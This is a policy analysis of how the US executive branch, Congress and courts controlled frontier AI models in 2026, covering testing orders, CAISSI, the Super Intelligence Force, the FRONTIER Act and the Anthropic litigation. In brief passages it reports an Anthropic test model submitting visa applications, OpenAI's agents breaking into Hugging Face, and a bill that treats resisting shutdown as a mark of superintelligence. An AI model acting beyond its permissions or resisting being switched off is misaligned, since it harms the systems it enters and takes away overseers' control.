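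Officials had worked on the draft order for weeks, with considerable advice from the industry. The order would have asked developers to show the government their frontier models up to 90 days before release. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks contacted the president in the hours before the ceremony. Sacks had already left his post as the White House's AI adviser. His objection surprised officials because he had earlier said he could accept the order, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*.

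Sacks and the executives argued that developers would treat a voluntary review as compulsory because they would fear what might happen if they released a model without it. The draft already disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but that evidently did not reassure them. Their prediction looks fairly good in hindsight, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 five weeks later. By then, however, the action against Anthropic had probably made OpenAI more cautious.

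Sacks also warned that reviews would slow minor updates to existing models. Officials answered that the draft covered only frontier models and that small updates would fall outside it. His other argument was that a later administration could turn a lightly used review system into a harsh one. Officials replied that the order would not bind a later administration anyway, which was legally correct. Sacks still had a point, because a successor who inherits a secret benchmark, trained staff and companies used to sharing their models could tighten the system much faster than one who had to build it.

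Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, twelve days after rejecting the first. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found two notable differences. The signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, although some people in the industry had wanted 14. It also required officials to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI. The May draft had named only the director, so the change gave Lutnick a formal place in the process.

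Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". A comparison of the two versions supports him, because under the signed one the government still defined which models to cover and helped choose their first users.

The episode fits Rudalevige's account of bargaining quite well. Trump could reject the draft, and people outside the government could persuade him to do so. But neither he nor Sacks appears to have produced a competing order, so the revision started from the text that administration officials had written. However, Trump may have wanted a testing order all along and objected only to the 90 days. In that case the delay shows less about his officials' influence, because they just corrected the part he disliked.

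### The testing centre and its independence

CAISSI cannot order a developer to do anything. Its influence depends on what it learns from testing models and who receives its findings, and in 2026 the White House gained more control over both.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In April a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, left within days of arriving. Associated Press reports that he was fired, while Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the White House asked him to resign. Some officials linked his departure to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk. His successor resigned after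 a few months, and NIST's head has also served as acting director since then.

In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's new order. The White House had already made it take down a May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued for giving security more weight in model evaluation, and the Hindustan Times report describes the order as a win for them.

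The halt has lasted much longer than the 60 days the order allowed for designing the framework. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The public can still read some of the centre's general advice, such as the autumn guidance on AI incidents, but not its findings from testing particular models.

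Control of the staff has also shifted. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to The Information, as relayed by CNA. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

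#### The case for moving it closer to the president

A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had made the change necessary. That is plausible because the centre's testers, the NSA and the officials negotiating with developers all need to know what a model can do, and in June they had only days to decide. A small unit inside a large department may also struggle to get attention. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, though Congress would have to provide most of the funding.

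As with the classified benchmark, there are good reasons to keep some results secret. The government could publish a summary and withhold the dangerous details, but someone would have to decide which details to withhold, and security officials tend to be cautious about what they release.

#### The case against

Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Cyber and intelligence officials have little reason to test whether a model gives bad financial advice.

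The critics have so far identified a risk that findings could be altered, but no known case of it. But if the centre does not publish its findings, outsiders have little chance of discovering an alteration. The April dismissal makes the risk more serious, since a director who remembers it may hesitate to report bad news to superiors about a company the president likes.

OpenAI has asked for the centre to have more staff and responsibilities. Its support suggests that the testers are competent, but OpenAI may also prefer civilian testers to security officials who might slow its releases. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told the Associated Press that the centre's purpose could become unclear now that the September accord requires companies to hire outside auditors.

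Independence alone would not make the centre's results reliable. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, says researchers have no standard process for testing agents in realistic conditions. Older tests check only whether an agent completed its task, such as booking the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. With $10 million a year, the centre is poorly placed to solve this problem.

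### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 as a way to coordinate federal AI policy. His announcement did not mention any power over companies, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was still in charge of the task force in mid-November, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how he and three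 vice chairs divided the work.

| Official | Regular post | Work on the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Chairs the Force and, with Cairncross, leads a group on carrying out the September accord |
| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Pentagon | Reporting and response, including how developers warn the government about breaches |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the civil service | Critical infrastructure |
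| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members, with Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Bessent. None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, although that department has the export powers and CAISSI.

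The Force has to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harms of overregulation. It asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said Sacks would lead the study. Sacks tried to stop the May order because he feared it would slow developers down, and he will now help determine which risks the president hears about. He has a better claim to the job than most critics of regulation because he knows the companies well, but a study he leads may not persuade people who disagree with his views.

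#### Whether it can give orders

In October, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning also covered late notification of incidents. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders were demanding notification before they had settled whether developers should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches, which is one of the questions in the Force's reported charter.

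Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter calls for ways to improve the federal response "under existing authorities". Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Force can ask a developer for information and warn it, but one of those agencies would have to bring any case.

The Justice Department created its own AI task force in a memorandum of 13 October, which it made public in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that this group is the department's main point of contact with the Force. It can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. This could stop two offices from pursuing the same company over the same incident. It also gives senior officials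 in Washington an early chance to discourage a case, though the memorandum, as Bracewell describes it, provides for notice and does not mention approval.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the Force for lacking congressional authorisation. The lack of authorisation makes it easy to change. The White House said it had set up the group for 120 days, so it may end in February unless Trump extends it. Until then, it can affect what companies expect. When its members met the accord's signatories on 3 December, they repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. This gave developers and the public one official answer to a technical question that several agencies might have answered differently.

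### The Federal Trade Commission after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until recently, the FTC had the best claim of any part of the federal government to investigate AI developers without taking instructions from the president. Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. A president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

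Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He accused neither of misconduct, and the only reason given in the letters was that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". They sued. The Court ruled six to three for Trump on 29 June 2026, as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution lets a president remove his subordinates at will. The 1935 decision now protects, at most, an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

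Roberts noted that the FTC enforces and administers some 80 statutes, and he considered such work the essence of executing the law. In a dissent that Kagan joined, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted that dozens of commissions would probably become purely executive agencies. Kagan's vote fits her 2001 article, in which she argued that presidential control depended on the choices of Congress, which could choose an independent commission. The majority did not decide the position of other agencies but indicated that its decision should not affect the Federal Reserve, according to Financial Express' *SCOTUS expands Trump powers over independent govt agencies*.

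The ruling changed less at the FTC than its fame suggests. The dismissals had already left two Republicans on the commission in 2025, and presidents already chose the chairman from among the commissioners. But a commissioner who wants to resist Trump can no longer hope that a court will protect her job.

This affects the commission's inquiry into leading AI developers, because Trump can now replace commissioners who disagree if he wants the inquiry to press harder on one developer or leave another alone. The commission would still have trouble winning a weak case, since it has to prove its allegations and a company can appeal to a federal court.

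As FTC chairman, Ferguson leads an investigation of companies whose cooperation he seeks as a vice chair of the Force. A developer that answers a friendly question from the Force may reasonably wonder whether the answer will be used in the investigation. The overlap is defensible because the Force needs someone who knows what consumer protection law can do. Developers could trust the arrangement more easily if the FTC explained how it keeps the two roles apart.

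*Slaughter* also limits how Congress could design a regulator for frontier AI. An agency that licensed models or punished developers for breaking safety rules would clearly exercise executive power. Congress could probably still require expert qualifications or a public explanation for each decision. But it could no longer count on courts to protect the agency's leaders from a president who wanted a model released or blocked for political reasons.

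### Information, legal power and disputes

The officials who learn most about a frontier model are often not the ones who can act on it.

| Unit | What it can learn | What it can do to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | How a model performs in tests, if the developer gives it access | Nothing on its own |
| NSA | Foreign hacking threats and a model's cyber abilities | Classify its model as a covered frontier model |
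| BIS | What a company exports, and to whom | Require an export licence |
| FTC | Whatever it can compel the company to hand over | Sue for unfair or deceptive practices |
| Justice Department | Evidence from its investigations | Prosecute crimes such as hacking |
| Super Intelligence Force | Incident reports, once developers have a system for sending them | Nothing on its own |

Suppose the NSA finds a new model alarming but Commerce thinks the danger is minor. The NSA's director can classify the model as covered, but that does not stop its release. He would have to persuade Lutnick to use the export powers or take the matter to the president. If their views were reversed, Lutnick could restrict foreign access to a model that the NSA considered harmless. The order's consultation requirements do not settle either disagreement.

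In practice, the White House settles such disputes, though not always at the same level. Trump personally settled the argument over the May order. Cairncross and other officials stopped CAISSI's publications, and nobody has reported that Trump took part. Disagreements within the Super Intelligence Force would presumably go to Wiles and then to Trump, because the group reports to them.

The executive branch is therefore most unified when the president takes an interest, because he can dismiss the officials who hold the legal powers, including, after *Slaughter*, the FTC's commissioners. On matters he is not following, the official who controls the draft, the test results or the licence has more room to decide. Developers seem to understand this. Musk and Zuckerberg took their objections to the May order straight to Trump, and OpenAI argued for preserving CAISSI's role when officials were weakening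 it in June.

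## What Congress can require, block or investigate

Congress did not vote on any of the decisions that kept frontier models from customers in 2026. Commerce acted against Fable 5 under a 2018 export statute, and officials needed no statute to ask OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Congress could take more control of these decisions by passing a new law, withholding money or investigating officials and companies. If it does not act, developers keep the legal right to release their models, and officials keep whatever influence their existing powers give them.

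### Why a majority cannot cancel an executive action

Congress once had an easier way to overrule officials. From the 1930s, it wrote many statutes that gave the executive a power but let one or both chambers cancel a particular use of it without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and immigration officials had suspended his deportation under a statute that let either chamber reverse their decision, which the House did in 1975. The Court held that a resolution changing someone's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and send it to the president, who can veto it.

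To overturn an executive action, Congress therefore needs either the consent of the president whose officials took it or two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the national emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, and twelve Republican senators joined the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds.

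The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets the Senate disapprove a recent agency regulation by simple majority, with no filibuster, but the president can still veto the disapproval. The act also excludes rules that apply only to a particular party, so it would probably not cover a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### The votes available from January 2027

According to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026), Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats by 4 December. They will also control 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Republicans are favoured to win the last two House seats in Louisiana's runoffs on 12 December, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. The House will probably divide 260 to 175.

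| Action in 2027 | Votes needed if every member votes | Republican votes that Democrats need |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None, and they can lose 42 of their own |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 30 and 11 |
| Reject a nominee in the Senate | 51 | None |
| Issue a committee subpoena | A majority of the committee, though many House chairs can act alone | None |

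Trump can lose 29 of 175 House Republicans, or 10 of 44 Republican senators, and still have a veto upheld. In both chambers, the deciding vote on an override therefore belongs to a Republican, who probably has good reasons to stay on friendly terms with him.

Support from both parties does not guarantee the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up approval of data centres and energy projects on federal land, passed the Senate by 62 to 33 in November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Fourteen Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats supported it, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026), but both votes fell below two-thirds. The shortfall mattered little because Trump had indicated that he would sign the bill, but a safety bill that he vetoed would need two-thirds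 in both chambers to become law.

The president might sign a safety law if it gave him something he wanted. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The obvious bargain would exchange federal safety duties for limits on state laws. Many Democrats dislike those limits, so Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, might need some of his 42 spare votes to pass it.

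### Withholding money and making officials spend it

Agencies may spend only money that Congress has appropriated. Congress can also forbid an agency to use that money for a particular purpose by attaching a rider to a spending bill. In 2014 it used a rider to stop the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct state medical marijuana laws, without changing the federal ban on the drug. A similar rider could forbid BIS to use any money or staff time on licence requirements for AI models on sale to the public.

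The president has to sign spending bills too, but they give Congress some bargaining power over him. Existing policy continues if an ordinary bill fails, but without a spending bill many agencies run out of money and close, which he may dislike as much as Congress does. Few legislators seem likely to close the government over a rider about export letters, though, and Trump would know that.

Congress can stop officials from spending money more easily than it can make them spend it. Even if it multiplied the $10 million budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, it might not get more testing. Zoe Lofgren, who is expected to chair the House Science Committee, told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*) that agencies were withholding money that Congress had told them to spend. She wants future laws to be "more prescriptive on how money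 is spent". A 1974 statute already limits such withholding, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. Stricter wording would help someone who sued, but it would not get testers hired while the case was in court.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most developed frontier-safety bill with sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023, and places more duties on larger developers. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

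| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Duties, in addition to those in the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with Commerce; report catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use |
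| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

A new under secretary at Commerce, appointed by the commerce secretary, would write the detailed rules and license the organisations that assess the largest developers. The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

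The licensed assessors would ask whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test could be lenient, because a very useful model might pass despite considerable risk. Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that reached dangerous capabilities with computation below the threshold would have no duties under the act.

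#### The power to stop a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, but section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

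The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. He would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but he could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Unless it had a constitutional claim, the developer could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order. Final orders would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew them repeatedly if he made a fresh finding each time.

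Commerce restricted Fable 5 for 18 days, so one provisional order could have covered the whole period. The order would also have let Lutnick bar American customers directly, which export law did not. He would have had to put his reasons in writing, state what would end the order, and send a copy to congressional committees within three days.

Fable 5 might not have posed a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. Helping someone build a cyber weapon counts only if the help is not publicly available, and Anthropic claimed that a Chinese model could already do everything described in the Amazon report.

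The act would also forbid the president and every agency from restricting a frontier model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the act's strongest limit on the executive, and it might cover informal requests, because it applies to "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model. But officials could try to avoid it by naming a different danger. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and Commerce would surely argue that it could still act on that ground. A developer would then have to convince a judge that the stated reason was not the real one.

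#### The proposed revision

An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption in the July bill had no end date but covered less. The bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

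On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline of a different version that would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for developers that let AI systems do most of the work of creating new models (recursive self-improvement). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

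LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no action after that. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it after 3 January. Trahan's version should pass a Democratic House more easily, but it offers less to Trump and to the four Republican senators whose votes Democrats need to end a filibuster.

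### Other bills that could stop a model

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models. The bills differ on which officials could stop a model and at what point.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who could stop a model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | The NSA, by recommending changes that a developer generally has to make before the first release |
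| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The homeland security secretary, when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | A licensing authority, before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Congress itself, through a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced development until a new safety agency exists |

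The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as speed up AI research, break into secured systems, or keep running when a person tries to switch it off. The bill's ban might cover existing models if a system had to meet only one or two of these criteria, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a system had to meet all of them, the ban might cover nothing for some time.

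Other legislators want to hold developers responsible for harm after it happens. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. A developer that expects to pay for damage may delay a launch, though the duty would not let anyone block one.

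Apart from the superintelligence ban, each bill in the table would leave decisions about particular models to executive officials. Congress has no staff who could test a model in the weeks before its release. It could name a single product in a statute, as it did in 2024 when it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or lose access to the US market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it for most of the year while he looked for a buyer. A president who disliked a ban on superintelligence could also try to suspend its enforcement.

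### Provisions that travel in the defence bill

Congress passed the TikTok law as part of a foreign aid package, which few members wanted to defeat over one app. It often attaches unrelated measures to the annual defence authorisation bill for the same reason. Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years, and members are reluctant to appear to vote against the armed forces.

Each chamber writes its own version of the defence bill. Leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiate a single text with party leaders and other committee chairs, and the chambers usually vote on it without being able to amend it. Much like Romer and Rosenthal's voters, a legislator who dislikes one provision has to choose between the whole bill and no bill, so a provision can become law even if it would have lost a separate vote.

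Congress enacted the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the Fable 5 order, as part of the 2018 defence bill. A defence bill can also survive a veto. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. A frontier-safety provision that he opposed would probably have its best chance in a defence bill. But the override votes came in the last weeks of his first term, on a bill that most Republicans had already supported. Republicans might rather remove an AI provision than fight him over it.

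Negotiators can refuse additions, and the chambers can remove them from other large bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By 1 December 2026, Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, both supported adding limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Those limits could slow Chinese developers but would not affect whether an American company may release a model.

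### Oversight and the June letter

Congress can supervise officials by checking their work regularly or by waiting for someone to complain. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms" in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In a police patrol, a committee checks a sample of an agency's decisions for mistakes. In a fire alarm system, Congress gives citizens and companies ways to find out what an agency is doing and to object. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which save them time and let them take credit for helping someone with a real grievance.

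Oversight that relies on complaints works badly if the people affected do not know what happened or are afraid to object. Commerce's letter to Anthropic was confidential by default, although its effects were obvious within hours. OpenAI had little reason to complain to Congress about officials whose goodwill it needed. If officials approve a dangerous model too easily, the people it might harm do not know there is anything to complain about. Frontier models therefore need more regular checking than most products. The intelligence committees, which already receive classified briefings, are best placed to review the NSA's secret threshold.

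The Fable 5 order did produce an alarm. On 18 June, six days after it took effect, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Besides his legal authority, they wanted to know:

- what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, and who had tested the models
- whether models from other developers had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard
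- whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before they issued the order
- what would persuade Commerce to withdraw it, and who in the administration would decide

Several of the letter's questions still have no clear public answer. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied, and four members acting on their own cannot compel him to. He relaxed the order on the day of the deadline, but this is weak evidence that the letter influenced him, because Anthropic and Commerce were already in the talks that ended the restrictions.

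The letter may have had more effect on legislation. Obernolte and Scott Franklin signed it, and five weeks later both were among the six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Section 8 of that bill would require much of what they had asked about, including notice to the developer, a chance to fix the problem, written reasons and stated conditions for ending an order. Ted Lieu, another signatory, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft before Commerce acted, so the order did not prompt their bill, though it probably gave them a clearer idea of what an emergency power should require.

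#### From letters to subpoenas

A committee can go beyond a letter and issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Democrats will control that power in both chambers from January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that they will ask how CAISSI's mission has changed and how staff changes have affected its independence, and that they will ask developers how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. The White House has already warned Democrats about their planned investigations, according to WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026).

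Officials can resist a subpoena for a long time. If one refuses to comply, the House or Senate can hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can also sue. House Democrats subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. With a delay that long, Congress would be learning about a model that had been obsolete for more than a year.

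Companies usually comply with Congress sooner than the executive branch does. They cannot claim the president's privilege to keep advice confidential, and a public fight with Congress is bad for business. They also have copies of much of what officials sent them. A committee that wanted to know what the administration asked of OpenAI in June 2026 might learn more, and faster, from OpenAI than from the White House.

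### Who decides what Congress considers

A bill can have enough support to pass and never reach a vote. *Setting the Agenda* (2005), by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, attributes this to the majority party's control of the House schedule. The party's leaders and committee chairs keep a bill from reaching the floor if it would pass against the wishes of most of the party's members. Suppose that in 2027 a bill overriding state AI laws had the support of 170 Republicans and 60 Democrats, with 200 Democrats opposed. Its 230 votes would be enough to pass it, but a Democratic speaker would be unlikely to schedule it because most Democrats were against it.

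As evidence, Cox and McCubbins show that bills rarely pass over the opposition of most majority-party members. Krehbiel doubts that this proves much about leaders, because a party whose members mostly agree will seldom lose, whether or not anyone is blocking bills. The two explanations lead to different predictions mainly when a bill splits the majority party, as preemption may well do.

Members can bypass the leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a House vote if 218 of them sign. In the example, the 170 Republicans would need 48 of the 60 Democrats to sign. Signing is harder than voting because it openly defies the leaders who hand out committee posts. But in November 2025 a petition forced a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, which Johnson had resisted.

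Congress also divides the subject among committees. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee share responsibility for the FRONTIER Act, while Foreign Affairs handles export controls. The bill would require copies of emergency orders to go to the commerce and judiciary committees, but not to Foreign Affairs or the intelligence committees. The legislators who know most about the Commerce Department's earlier use of its export powers might therefore not see the orders.

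The majority also decides who asks the questions. In November 2026, House Republicans left the Intelligence Committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*). Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed its Republican chairman and promised to pursue the matter next year, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

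Some Democrats want a single committee for AI. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the danger from automated AI research is too urgent for the usual process and calls for a committee with members from both chambers. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a House panel. By November, according to Semafor, several Democrats due to lead committees were trying to stop it because it would take over some of their subjects. On 1 December, Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

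The incoming chairs have an obvious interest in the outcome, but their argument is reasonable. Existing committees have experienced staff and the power to send bills to the floor, while a select committee may have neither. The House committee on competition with China, created in 2023, can investigate and recommend but cannot approve legislation. A similar AI committee could gather evidence from developers and several departments at once but would then have to hand its proposals to the chairs who had opposed it. The House can give a select committee more power, as it did in 2002 when it let one assemble the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security, after twelve standing committees had made their recommendations.

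## What courts can stop, and how quickly

A federal judge can act on frontier AI only after someone sues, whereas Congress can take it up whenever its leaders choose. In 2026, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon labeling it a supply chain risk, and one of its customers sued over the export order against Fable 5. Nobody appears to have sued over the delay to GPT-5.6, so no judge could consider whether officials had gone too far.

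### Who can sue, and when

The Constitution limits federal courts to actual disputes, so a plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Anthropic could easily show standing because it had lost government contracts.

The standing rules favour people who want a model released over people who want it stopped. A company can point to the sales it loses when officials take its model off the market. Someone who fears that a new model will help terrorists can point only to a risk she shares with everyone else, which courts usually consider too speculative. Even with standing, she could rarely make an agency act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the FDA to stop states from executing people with drugs the agency had not approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review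 an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

The dispute must also be ripe, meaning that the government has done something definite enough for a judge to assess. A developer would struggle to challenge Executive Order 14409, because the order doesn't require developers to do anything. A company can sometimes sue before officials act against it, but it has to show a credible threat that they will.

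Finally, a court can rule only if its ruling would still make a difference, so withdrawing a restriction may make the case moot, but not always. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took a man off its No Fly List during his lawsuit and said it would not put him back based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it would refrain from listing him again for similar conduct.

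The Supreme Court can decline to hear most of the appeals it receives, but it can't take up a case that nobody has brought.

### Relief before the final ruling

A lawsuit can last for years, so a developer may care more about what happens in the first month. To get a preliminary injunction, it must show that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. The judge also weighs the public interest and the harm to the government. A stay suspends a government order or a lower court's ruling while proceedings continue, and the test is much the same. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, which usually lasts no more than 14 days.

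Before 2025, a single district judge could often block a federal policy nationwide. The Supreme Court restricted this practice in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship. It held, by six votes to three, that judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The ruling did not prevent class actions, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, and it left open whether courts may set aside an agency's rule for everyone.

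*CASA* makes little difference when the government targets one developer, because a court may need to bind every agency to give that developer complete relief. It would matter more if a president restricted all frontier models at once. A developer that won an injunction could then release its model, but its competitors would have to sue for themselves or join a class action.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

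Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions, but not those on autonomous killing and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Both positions are reasonable,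 and the courts did not have to choose between them because everyone agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude.

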